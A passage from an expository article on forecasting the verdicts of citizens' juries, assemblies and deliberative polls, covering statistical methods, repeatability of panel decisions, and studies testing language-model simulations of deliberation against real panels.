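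Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2021 college poll with a model that does account for each group's starting opinion. They used language models to code 6,232 statements from 116 groups. When a group's statements on a proposal were half a unit more supportive, on a scale from 0 (against) to 2 (in favour), its average rating of the proposal afterwards was about 0.8 points higher out of 10. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but not clearly stronger for new arguments than for familiar ones. Participants who said nothing on a proposal also tended to move with the discussion, although less than speakers did. This makes it less likely that speakers were just announcing a change of mind they had already made. But this wasn't an experiment, so the briefing could have moved both groups of participants.

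These studies use transcripts to help explain why opinions changed, but a forecaster doesn't have transcripts in advance. An AI would have to predict what the participants will say to one another. This is easier for a large poll, because a few unusual conversations among a hundred groups have little effect on the overall result. In a citizens' jury of 34 people, one persuasive member could have a large effect.

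There is less evidence for social pressure, at least in deliberative polls. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue in 21 polls. It found that members did not routinely become more alike, move towards the nearer extreme, or adopt the views of socially advantaged members. The format limits social pressure because participants fill in their final questionnaires in private and never vote in front of the group. The Dutch climate assembly voted openly, so an AI trained on deliberative polls might underestimate social pressure in an assembly like that.

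### Predicting informed opinion from a survey

In the 1990s, the political scientists Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus, and Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter developed a method for estimating what a better-informed public would think. It needs only an ordinary survey that includes some factual questions. Researchers compare the opinions of well-informed people with those of poorly informed people who are otherwise similar, then use the differences to calculate what everyone would say if they were well informed.

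A simple version, with one personal characteristic, is the regression

p = a + b·K + c·D + d·K·D

Here p is the probability that a person supports a proposal, and K is the person's knowledge, from 0 for no correct answers to 1 for all correct. D is 1 for renters and 0 for homeowners. The last term lets knowledge affect the two groups differently.

Suppose the proposal is a limit on rent increases, and the survey data give a = 0.40, b = −0.10, c = 0.40 and d = −0.20. Support among owners then falls from 40% at no knowledge to 30% at full knowledge, and among renters from 80% to 50%. Suppose also that half the population rents, and average knowledge is 0.4 among renters and 0.6 among owners. The equation gives current support of 68% among renters and 34% among owners, or 51% overall.

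The crucial step is to set K to 1 for everybody and leave D unchanged. This treats everyone as fully informed but keeps renters as renters and owners as owners. Support becomes 50% among renters and 30% among owners, so the estimate of informed support is 40%, down from a narrow majority. Real applications use many characteristics, such as age, income and education, and usually a curve that keeps p between 0 and 1, but the step is the same.

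In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus applied this approach to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, two large academic surveys. Low and uneven knowledge distorted measured opinion, making the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

The method assumes that a renter who learned more would come to think like renters who already know more. This could easily be false. People who know a lot about housing policy may have learned it because they work for a landlord or a tenants' union, and their jobs could explain their opinions better than their knowledge does. The regression also doesn't account for the briefing, so it gives the same forecast whether the briefing is good or bad.

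Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, tested the method directly by comparing its estimates with the results of a deliberative poll on the same respondents, and found the two broadly similar. Political awareness strongly affected individuals' opinions, but many of these effects cancelled out. The changes in the totals were therefore rather modest, though on a significant minority of issues they were substantial.

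This is encouraging, given how little the regression requires, but estimates can be "broadly similar" to the results and still miss the largest changes. Suppose a poll moves opinion by 2 points on eight questions and by 15 points on two. A method that predicts no movement would come within 2 points on eight of the ten, and most people would call its estimates broadly similar to the results, but it would miss by 15 points on the only two questions where deliberation made much difference. A better test would compare the regression's errors with those of the no-change baseline on each question.

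Westwood's finding about knowledge also raises a doubt about why the regression works when it does. If the people who learn most over a weekend are no more likely than others to change their minds, the regression may produce a similar total without capturing what changes participants' minds. The two findings are still compatible, because years of following politics may affect opinions in ways that learning a few facts in a weekend does not.

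### Predicting a group's verdict from its members' views

The regression estimates a share of opinion, but a jury or an assembly has to reach a decision. In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed predicting such decisions from the members' initial positions using a "social decision scheme", a rule that gives the probability of each group verdict for every possible split among the members. "The majority wins" is one scheme. Researchers calculate how often groups would reach each verdict under several schemes and see which scheme best matches what real groups do.

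Suppose 60% of the population supports a proposal, and organisers draw groups of five at random. The chance that a group contains exactly three supporters is 34.6%. For four it is 25.9%, and for five it is 7.8%. If the majority always wins, the group approves the proposal with a probability equal to the sum of these, 68.3%. Other schemes give very different forecasts from the same starting point:

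| Scheme | Approves | Rejects | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority wins | 68.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| At least four of the five must agree | 33.7% | 8.7% | 57.6% |
| One supporter is enough to convince the rest | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The last scheme suits puzzles where anyone who sees the answer can prove it to the others, but it doesn't suit disputes about values well, because a single supporter of a position is unlikely to be able to prove it.

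For large panels, the majority scheme gives almost the same forecasts as the no-change baseline. In an assembly of 101 people drawn from the same population, supporters would form the initial majority about 98% of the time, so the scheme predicts that the side that starts ahead will win. It would have predicted a defeat for the Trans-Pacific Partnership in Dallas, where support started at 47% and ended at 74%. A scheme based only on initial positions can allow for such reversals by giving the minority some chance of winning, but it can't predict which minorities will win, because that depends on what people hear during the weekend.

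## Would a second panel on the same question decide the same?

A forecaster could know exactly what the whole country would think after deliberating and still get a panel's verdict wrong, because chance determines who sits on the panel. If a second panel on the same question would often decide differently, a single forecast will often be wrong about one of them. The repeatability limit is the best accuracy any forecaster could reach given this variation. An AI that calls 80% of majorities correctly has done poorly if the limit is 98%, and about as well as anyone could if the limit is 81%.

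### The limit from sampling alone

Suppose 55% of the population would support a proposal after deliberation, and organisers draw 150 people at random. The standard error, which measures how far a panel's share typically falls from the population's, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.55 × 0.45/150) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 points. The true share is 5 points above the halfway mark, which is 1.23 standard errors, so the panel will have a majority in favour about 89% of the time. In the other 11% of cases the panel votes no, although the population would have said yes.

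Two such panels agree if both say yes or both say no. The chance of this is 0.891² + 0.109², or about 81%. The table gives both figures for other levels of support and other panel sizes, ignoring ties. A panel of 35 is about the size of an average citizens' jury.

| True support | 35 members: majority in favour / two panels agree | 150 members | 500 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 59% / 52% | 69% / 57% | 81% / 70% |
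| 55% | 72% / 60% | 89% / 81% | 99% / 98% |
| 60% | 89% / 80% | 99% / 99% | Nearly 100% for both |

The first figure in each cell is the repeatability limit for that question, because a forecaster can do no better than always predict the likelier verdict. Organisers can't observe this limit directly, but they can put bounds on it by observing how often pairs of panels agree. If two panels agree on a share A of many questions, the limit across those questions lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. For an agreement rate of 81%, the limit is between 81% and 89%. The upper figure applies if every question is like the 55% example above. The lower figure applies if 62% of the questions are certain and the other 38% are coin tosses, because a forecaster then gets all of the first group right and half of the second.

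The rate at which panels disagree sets an exact lower limit on a forecaster's expected Brier score. A forecaster who states the true probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two panels disagree. A disagreement rate of 19% therefore means that nobody can expect a score below about 0.097. The previous section's simple rule, which gave the initial majority a 70% or a 94% chance of surviving, scored 0.123. If pairs of panels disagreed on a quarter of such questions, the lowest expected score would be 0.125, and an AI could not be expected to beat the rule.

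Most organisers stratify their samples, which makes two panels slightly more likely to agree. Suppose the 55% is the average of 75% support in one half of the population and 35% in the other, and organisers take exactly 75 people from each half. The standard error falls from 4.1 to 3.7 points, and the chance that two panels agree rises from 81% to 84%.

Verdicts are hardest to forecast when support is near the threshold, so if adoption requires 75%, a proposal with 74% support is hard to forecast and one with 52% is easy. In the Dutch climate assembly, the recommendation on sharing seldom-used goods got 74% support and failed. If 74% was also the true level of support, a second assembly of 175 people would have adopted the same text more than a third of the time.

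### Variation that sampling leaves out

These calculations treat a panel as 150 people who decide independently, but the members talk to one another and all hear the same speakers.

Talking in small groups makes members' final opinions more alike, even when organisers assign people to groups at random. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures this similarity as the share of the variation in final opinions that lies between groups rather than within them. The similarity multiplies the variance of the panel's result by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size. If ρ is 0.05 and the groups have 15 members, the factor is 1.7, so a result from 150 people is only as precise as one from 88 independent people.

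Speakers, facilitators and briefings affect everyone on a panel at once. Suppose that, because of differences in these, the share that a panel is heading for varies from event to event with a standard deviation of 5 points. Both this figure and the value of ρ are invented, but they show how differently the two kinds of variation respond to a larger panel. True support is again 55%:

| Variation included | Two panels of 150 agree | Two panels of 500 agree |
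|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 81% | 98% |
| Sampling and small groups | 71% | 92% |
| Sampling and events | 66% | 70% |
| All three | 63% | 69% |

The effects of unusual conversations mostly cancel out in a larger panel, but everyone on it still gets the same briefing and hears the same speakers. With 5 points of variation between events, two panels of a million people each would agree only 73% of the time.

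In the study of 21 deliberative polls mentioned in the previous section, small groups did not routinely exaggerate the view they started with. This is somewhat reassuring, because if they did, small chance differences in who sat at which table could grow into a large difference in the result. Across 372 groups, average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases, and the average movement was 0.022 towards the middle on a scale from 0 to 1. Members' opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but the spread shrank by only 0.013 on average. These changes were small even though the typical participant moved by 0.20.

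But these averages don't measure how far groups in the same poll diverge on the same question, as ρ does. A deliberative poll is well suited to measuring this divergence because its groups share a briefing and differ only in their members, moderators and conversations. Goyal and colleagues found a link between arguments and opinion change, and each group hears different arguments, which is a reason to expect some divergence.

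The choice of speakers probably matters more in small juries on emotional subjects. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* (Walker, Egan and colleagues, 2019) describes a jury of 15 New Zealanders that met in March 2018. It heard seven speakers, including one ethicist on each side, a disabled man and a Māori speaker who both opposed changing the law, and a relative of a woman who had publicly sought the change before she died. When the jurors listed their reasons for supporting a new law, the first item on the whiteboard was "Emotive plea from expert". Another organiser could reasonably have invited a different relative, or none, and a forecaster can't easily know how moving a speaker will be.

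### Two juries, the same witnesses

A few organisers have deliberately repeated a panel by holding a "jury pair", in which two separate groups go through the same programme. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) ran one in Greater Manchester for *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*. Each jury met for three days and heard the same five witnesses, and 17 people completed each. The organisers balanced both juries by sex, age, ethnicity, education and initial views on privacy.

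The jurors considered whether Britain's National Health Service (NHS) should create linked, de-identified records from patients' files, and who should have access to them. Both juries supported creating the records, by 17 votes to 0 in the first and 13 to 4 in the second. Both preferred giving patients a choice over just publishing the plans, though the first did so by only 9 votes to 8. Both also preferred an opt-out system over an opt-in one, by 16 to 1 and 12 to 5.

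They agreed less about access. The table shows how many of the 17 jurors would have allowed each use, before and after deliberation:

| Who wants the records, and why | Jury 1 | Jury 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 10 → 15 | 7 → 17 |
| NHS staff studying prescriptions | 15 → 15 | 14 → 17 |
| University staff studying prescriptions | 9 → 15 | 14 → 14 |
| Local authorities planning care homes | 4 → 10 | 6 → 6 |
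| A private company comparing deaths after surgery for a hospital | 5 → 10 | 1 → 6 |
| An insurance company setting premiums | 2 → 3 | 0 → 1 |
| A drug company considering research on a genetic disease | 7 → 12 | 5 → 10 |

After deliberation, the juries had the same majority on five of the seven uses and opposite majorities on local authorities and the private company. On each of those two, one jury cast 10 votes in favour and the other 6. If both juries came from an evenly split population, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time. Across the seven uses, the final shares differed by 14 points on average, compared with about 10 points expected from sampling alone. With so few questions, the extra 4 points could easily be due to chance too.

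The two disagreements had different causes. On the private company, both juries gained five supporters and ended up on opposite sides only because the first had started with four more. A forecaster that knew each jury's first survey and the likely shift could have got both right. On local authorities, the first jury gained six supporters, while in the second, three people changed their minds in each direction and the total stayed the same. A forecaster could not have predicted that difference from the first surveys.

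With the three votes on the records themselves included, the two juries had the same majority on eight of ten questions. Taken at face value, this puts the repeatability limit for juries of 17 between 80% and 89%. But ten related questions put to one pair of juries are far too few for a reliable estimate, and another pair might well have agreed on six or on all ten.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on another pair of juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 people and spent five days on the same programme with the same facilitators. Jurors chose between three automated systems. The first fully explained its decisions but was less accurate than a human expert, the second gave partial explanations and was as accurate as the expert, and the third gave no explanation but was more accurate than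 the expert.

The two juries voted similarly on diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients and a criminal justice case. In the two medical cases, 31 and 33 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system. But for screening job applicants, the Manchester jury gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. If both juries had come from the same population, a gap that large in the vote for the middle system would occur less than 2% of the time in any one case, and about 7% of the time in at least one of four. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the gap wasn't due only to which jurors were drawn. The discussions may have contributed, or the two cities may really differ.

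Connected Health Cities, a health-data programme in the north of England, held a pair of juries in Manchester and York. Its organisers drew the two juries from different regions, so here too any difference between the verdicts could reflect a difference between the regions. A proper repeat requires drawing both groups from one pool and assigning people to them at random.

Jury pairs also understate how much panels can differ, because both juries in a pair have the same witnesses, materials and facilitators. To see what happens when these change too, we have to compare panels that different organisers held on the same subject, usually in different countries.

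### The same subject in different countries

Genetically modified food is the clearest case of agreement. Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues (2009), in *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics*, compared panels in France, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland. Where they could, they used consensus conferences, in which a small group of citizens questions experts and writes a joint report. The panels arose in quite different circumstances, but they almost always recommended more caution than governing elites favoured.

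Those circumstances varied a great deal. An earlier comparison of Denmark, France and the United States, *Deliberative innovation to different effect* (Dryzek and Tucker, 2008), found that Denmark made such panels a regular part of policymaking, France used them as a management tool, and in the United States they were used for advocacy. If the organisers' purposes determined the verdicts, we would expect the verdicts to have varied more than they did.

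But "precautionary" is a broad category. It could cover both a panel that wants a moratorium and one that wants better labels, though these verdicts would affect a seed company very differently. A forecaster that always predicted "more cautious than the government" would have an excellent record on this subject even if it could not predict any panel's specific recommendations.

*When Citizens Decide* (Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues, 2011) compares the electoral-reform assemblies of British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario, which each asked randomly selected citizens to spend most of a year designing an electoral system. British Columbia's assembly had 160 randomly selected members, according to Lang (2007), and reported in 2004. Ontario's had just over 100 and reported in 2007.

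The citizens' assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario both rejected the same existing system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat, but they picked different replacements. Each chose between the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several of them, and a mixed-member system, which combines district seats with extra seats that bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. British Columbia's members preferred the single transferable vote by 123 votes to 31, and Ontario's preferred a mixed-member system by 75 to 25. Support for the single transferable vote was 80% in one assembly and 25% in the other. Two random samples of this size from the same population would almost never differ this much.

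Most of the explanations concern differences between the two events. French (2012), in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, points out that British Columbia had recently had two extreme elections. In 1996 the party with the most votes lost, and in 2001 the opposition won only two seats. Ontario had had no elections that extreme. Ontario's assembly also inherited an all-party committee's recommended criteria for judging electoral systems.

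The teachers may have mattered too. Members began with almost no knowledge of electoral systems and learned about them from each assembly's academic staff. Fournier and colleagues saw no bias in how the staff presented the options, but in a passage that French quotes, they find it "hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all". On a subject this technical, different teachers could plausibly lead similar people to different conclusions. Teachers probably have less influence on a question like assisted dying, where most people already have an opinion.

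The Dutch assembly proposed keeping its country's proportional list system with some changes, so all three assemblies favored some form of proportional representation. An AI that forecast "proportional" would have been right all three times, while one that learned from British Columbia and forecast "single transferable vote" would have been wrong about the other two. Anyone who reports a repeatability limit needs to say how specific the verdicts are, because assemblies that all agree on the general question may hardly agree on the details.

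Panels on assisted dying also look similar at first:

| Panel | Members | Verdict on allowing some form of assisted dying |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2018 | 15 | Nine firmly in favour, five firmly against, one uncertain; no agreed verdict |
| Jersey, 2021 | 23 | 78% in favour |
| France, 2022–23 | 184 | 76% in favour |
| England, 2024 | 28 | 20 in favour (71%) |

Every panel had a majority for changing the law. The New Zealand result is the weakest, but chance alone could explain it. If 75% of the population would have been in favour after deliberation, a random jury of 15 would have had nine or fewer supporters about 15% of the time.

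The organisers in New Zealand had asked the jury to try to agree, and the jury reported that it could not. Under majority rule the same 15 people would have said yes. Walker and colleagues found that most jurors leaned towards a change in the law at the start, while some were unsure and one was opposed. By the end nearly all were firmly for or against it, and four of the five opponents had started out unsure or in favour. A second jury might have divided quite differently, since many of its members would presumably also have started out persuadable.

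In all of these examples the majority ended up where surveys would have put it, but opinion moved a long way in the deliberative polls that eight Texas electricity companies held between 1996 and 1998. The companies asked their customers how to meet future demand for power, and the average share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. At least six of the eight polls must have ended with a majority in favour, because if three had finished at 50% or below, the other five would have needed to average more than 100%. The polls used the same method within a few years of one another in a single state, so they show that a large change can recur under similar conditions, but not that it would recur under a different organiser.

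A second panel's verdict can also depend on when it meets. In 2005, 57% of voters in British Columbia backed their assembly's proposal in a referendum, just short of the 60% it needed. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% did. Referendum voters are not a panel, but panels draw their members from the same changing public. If organisers wait four years to repeat a panel, a different verdict may be due more to changes over those years than to the unreliability of panels.

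### Why panels might agree

Agreement between panels is good news for a forecaster whatever causes it, but some causes make it much less impressive as evidence about deliberation.

The panels may agree because their members already agreed when they arrived. The two Manchester juries allow a rough check. Before hearing any witnesses, they had the same majority on six of the seven uses of patient records, and afterwards on five. Deliberation therefore did not make the juries' verdicts more alike overall, and most of the final agreement could have come from opinions that people in Greater Manchester already shared. The same is probably true of the panels on assisted dying, which met in places where surveys had long found majorities in favour.

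Questions like these have a high repeatability limit, but the no-change baseline also predicts them correctly, so they give an AI little chance to show that it understands deliberation. The most useful test questions are ones where panels reliably change their minds in the same direction. In one small example, the drug company's request for patient records, support rose by five votes in both juries, turning a minority into a majority each time. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to know more than the first survey's results.

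Even when two juries change their views in the same direction, the briefing may be the cause. Both Manchester juries heard the same researcher argue that patient records help to improve treatment, and the same campaigner argue for tighter control. If the researcher was the better speaker, both juries would have moved towards sharing data, and a third jury with other witnesses might not have. The organisers' precautions against bias included an independent panel that reviewed the witnesses and much of the material. Most jurors reported no bias, but a few did, and one thought differences in the quality of the presentations were a deliberate attempt to manipulate the jury.

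A strong effect of the briefing isn't a problem for forecasting, as long as the protocol fixes the briefing and the speakers. It would be a problem for anyone who treats the verdict as what informed citizens in general would think. If two fair briefings lead to opposite verdicts, the verdict depends on which one the organiser chooses, and a dishonest organiser could choose the one that produces the verdict they want.

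Group pressure can also produce consistency. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, brought back the same juries without their members knowing. They changed the pseudonyms participants saw, so people believed they were working with strangers, and then gave them a similar case. The juries were as consistent as individuals, but partly because discussion hardened the majority's initial opinion. A jury that leaned one way at the start therefore tended to end up there again.

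That kind of consistency doesn't carry over to a new jury. Hu and colleagues gave the same people a slightly different case, but a forecaster needs to know whether different people would decide the same case the same way. If discussion mainly strengthens the initial majority, two juries drawn from an evenly divided population will often start on opposite sides by chance and finish further apart. The small groups in deliberative polls didn't generally become more extreme, so this divergence is a greater worry for panels that must reach a joint decision.

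Organisers could separate most of these explanations by running four panels on one question. Two independent teams would each write a briefing, choose speakers and run two panels. All the participants would come from a single pool and be assigned to panels by lot. Differences between panels run by the same team would reflect sampling and conversation, while consistent differences between the teams would reflect the teams' choices. Surveying all the participants at the start would show how much of the agreement between panels already existed. A single question would give only a rough answer, so the organisers would have to repeat this on several.

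This design would still miss any bias that all the panels share. Only about 6% of the registered voters invited to the electoral-reform assemblies responded. If people who accept are more open to change than their neighbours, every panel will lean the same way. The panels could then agree almost perfectly, and an AI could forecast their verdicts almost perfectly, even though the rest of the population would have decided differently.

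## Can current AI systems forecast what real panels decide?

A developer can get an AI to predict a panel's verdict in three ways. One is to have language models play the members and deliberate, then count their votes. Another is to collect human judgments that cost less than a panel, such as people's opinions after a ten-minute conversation, and extrapolate from them. The simplest is to give the AI the question, the briefing and the first survey, and ask what the result will be.

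Researchers have compared simulated panel members with a real deliberative poll, and the simulations did badly. Some indirect evidence for extrapolation is encouraging. Nobody appears to have published scored, direct forecasts for panels whose results the AI could not already have known.

### A simulated panel on nuclear power

In 2017 a deliberative poll in South Korea considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered one survey before receiving any information, another after studying the arguments, and a last one after a three-day session. Among members who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after the study period and 59.2% at the end.

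The committee that ran the poll released the individual records from the first survey. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used them in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* to build an artificial version of the panel. They drew 498 records that matched the real panel in initial opinion, sex and age. For each record, they gave a language model the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's answers.

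These 498 agents took the first survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and took the survey again. They then talked in 83 groups of six for three rounds. In each round, every agent read the discussion so far and spoke once. Jang and colleagues repeated all of this with six models. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side. The last column comes from a separate run in which each agent talked only to itself.

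| | First survey | After reading | After discussion | After talking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

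The real panel wanted to resume construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. Their final shares for resuming were all too low, by 10 to 29 points, so averaging the six models doesn't help. The average is 41%, almost 18 points below the real share.

Much of the error was present before any discussion, since the agents' first answers ranged from 29% to 89%. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the models correctly identified the group more favourable to nuclear power in at least 17 of 21 comparisons, but they missed the groups' actual shares by 10 to 32 points on average. Reading the arguments then lowered support for resuming construction in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, while the real panel became slightly more favourable after the study period.

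### Are the agents listening to each other?

As a control, Jang and colleagues ran a "sealed monologue", in which each agent went through the same three rounds but saw only its own earlier statements. Removing the other five group members changed the final share by at most 9 points, and in four of the six models the isolated agents ended up closer to the real panel. If the discussion were changing the agents' positions, the difference should have been large.

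Jang and colleagues found the same thing in an earlier set of debates on policy questions from Korean national surveys. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides over three rounds, but in five of the six models the groups ended in nearly the same place when the agents talked alone. With GPT-6-sol, groups that began unanimously in favour, evenly split or unanimously against also finished close together on six of seven questions, so the end point seems to depend mostly on the model.

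In another test, each Shin-Kori agent was shown an argument against the position it held after reading the summaries, and only the argument's label varied. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the label presented the argument as their own previous statement, 75% when there was no label, 34% when the label credited an expert and 18% when it credited another participant. In every model, agents were less likely to switch when the argument was credited to another participant than when it had no label.

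People may well trust experts more than strangers too, so that gap isn't odd in itself. But a person would probably object to being told they had just argued for the side they oppose, and at least 81% of the agents in every model accepted this. Real participants also seem to change their views in response to their peers' arguments, as Westwood and Goyal and colleagues found. A simulation in which peers have less influence than anonymous text is unlikely to reproduce that.

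Prior exposure to the poll's result doesn't explain the models' errors. The poll was nine years old and its result was public, and when Jang and colleagues asked the six models about it without giving them a role to play, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers therefore reran the simulation with a fictional plant name. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, and three moved further away.

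If anything, having the outcome in their training data may have helped the models. With the fictional name, five of the six models produced lower support for resuming construction in the first survey, by 4 to 26 points. The real name may have led the models to draw on the panel's decision, or just on other training text about Korean nuclear power.

### How the undecided change the comparison

The no-change baseline predicts that the final share will still be 57.0%, and it misses by only 2.2 points. This small error, which makes it look far better than the simulations, depends on leaving out the undecided, who made up 35.8% of the real panel at first and 3.3% at the end. Support for resuming construction rose from 36.6% to 57.2% of the whole panel, so on that measure the baseline misses by more than 20 points. If the rules had required more than half of all members to support resuming, the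 baseline would have predicted the wrong verdict.

A fairer comparison uses all three answers. One measure of the distance between two sets of shares is the smallest percentage of people who would have to change their answer to turn one set into the other.

| Forecast | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Distance from the final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 32.5 points |
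| No change, with the undecided split evenly | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 6.1 points |
| No change, with the undecided split like everyone else | 57.0% | 43.0% | 0% | 3.5 points |
| The six simulated discussions | – | – | 0% to 27% | 13 to 29 points |
| Actual result | 57.2% | 39.5% | 3.3% | – |

On this measure, all the simulated discussions beat the plain baseline. But deliberation usually gives people an opinion, so a better baseline would divide up the undecided, and either way of doing this easily beats all six models. Splitting them in the same proportions as everyone else is about as accurate as any forecast could be, since two random samples from the same population would typically differ by about 3 points. An AI should have to beat this amended baseline.

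The simulations might still be useful if they got the starting point wrong but the change right. We can check this by adding each model's change between its first and last surveys to the real panel's starting 57.0%. This gives 58.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1, 62.9% for GPT-4.1-mini and 54.2% for GPT-6-sol, all within 5 points of the real result and on the correct side. But it gives 42.5% for Claude-Haiku-5.5, 32.5% for GPT-6-luna and 11.0% for Qwen-3.8-flash. Only DeepSeek's figure is closer to the real result than the baseline, which missed by 2.2 points, and nobody could have known in advance which model to trust.

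Jang and colleagues also told each agent how its real counterpart had answered the first survey. This reduced the final error to between 5 and 16 points, but mostly because the agents followed the prompt. Many agents took a different view after reading the summaries, but at least 88% of those still ended on the side given in the prompt. The method is therefore nearly equivalent to the no-change baseline, but takes much more computing.

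The study covers only one real poll, and opinion among its decided members barely moved, which favors the baseline. The simulated discussion left out much of the real event, including moderators, expert presentations and questions to the experts. The simulation described each person with only five facts, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. Better simulations are possible, but their designers would have to show that they work.

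### Simulated assemblies on other subjects

*Can LLMs deliberate?* presents DelibSim, a test environment that covers more subjects than the Korean study. It measures whether groups of models deliberate as human groups do, not whether they reach the same verdict. Five agents take a survey that members of a real citizens' assembly took, discuss the subject for two rounds and take the survey again. The researchers did 1,980 runs with 11 combinations of models on 12 assembly topics. In a third of the runs, the agents took both surveys without any discussion, for comparison.

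Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports that the agents' discussions scored almost as well as a real European deliberative poll on qualities such as respect and justification, averaging 2.94 out of 4 under automated scoring, compared with 2.98. But the agents disagreed much less, with an average distance of about 6.5 between two agents' survey answers, compared with 18.8 between two human members' answers. Discussion then brought the humans closer together by an average of 1.2, while the agents moved slightly further apart.

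This lack of variety matters for forecasting even if a model gets the average opinion roughly right. If the agents are much alike, they will tend to vote together, and a simulated assembly will give 95% support to proposals that might not reach 75% in a real one. Jang and colleagues found the same uniformity on a Korean survey question that asked people to pick two options. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair almost half the time, while two real people matched in this way did so 4% to 8% of the time.

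Adding more simulated respondents doesn't correct an error that they all share. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a test on ordinary polls by the survey company Verasight, reports that going from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The simulation was within about 2 points on presidential approval, which pollsters measure constantly, but up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of humans, so it has a stake in this result, but the pattern is plausible, and panels mostly discuss newer or less prominent questions.

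DelibSim also measures whether people who agree about the reasons agree about the policies. For each pair of members, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of various arguments and another between their rankings of the policy options. The Deliberative Reason Index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average gap between the two correlations)

If a pair's ratings of the arguments correlate at 0.6 and their policy rankings at 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the index for that pair is 0.8. People who disagree about everything can still score highly if their disagreement over policy matches their disagreement over the arguments.

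Deliberation raised the index by about 0.10 in the human assemblies. In the model groups it raised it by about 0.03, and only when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The model groups' largest gain, about 0.24, was on a practical question, what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their index fell on the ethically contested questions of Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala, Sweden, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a stand-in for answers about values.

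Flechtner then tried to create disagreement by sorting real members of three assemblies into five clusters according to their views and telling each agent to hold one cluster's views. The agents now started out further apart than real members do, at 27.7, but the index did not improve over 60 deliberations. They came to agree more about the arguments but not about policy preferences, which are what a forecaster has to predict. Among the human members, agreement had grown more on the policies than on the arguments.

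Richer profiles might do better. In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri models agents on how real assembly members reasoned and argued, to see whether the agents can reproduce those patterns.

### Predicting particular people

A forecaster can also start from what actual participants have written. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind, does this to draft statements that a group will endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

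In a typical session, about five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model, the "personalised reward model", uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. The real participants then rank the winning drafts and criticise the one they like best, and the system writes a revised version.

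The second model is a small forecaster of human verdicts, and real people judge its choices within minutes. The results suggest it works fairly well. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the system, tests that removed one component at a time showed that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed.

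The 56% figure depends on how well the machine writes and how good the human mediators were, as well as on how accurate the predictions are, so it can't be read as an accuracy rate. The task is also easier than forecasting a panel. The reward model predicts how each person will react to a text, given what they thought about the same subject a few minutes earlier. A panel forecaster has to predict what the members will think after a weekend of hearing other people, often before anyone knows who the members will be.

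Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to stand in for participants. They used records of 1,662 of these mediated discussions, in which each person had written an opinion and then a criticism of the group's draft statement. Given the question, the person's opinion and the draft, the models learned to write the criticism. In one example, a participant worried that a harsh wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, and the larger trained model made much the same point.

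The researchers then replaced the real criticisms with the model's and let the mediator write a revised statement as usual. Statements based on the trained models' criticisms scored about as well as those based on the real ones, even when the model replaced everyone in the group. No participant or question appeared in both the training and the test data, so these results could not come from memorized people or topics.

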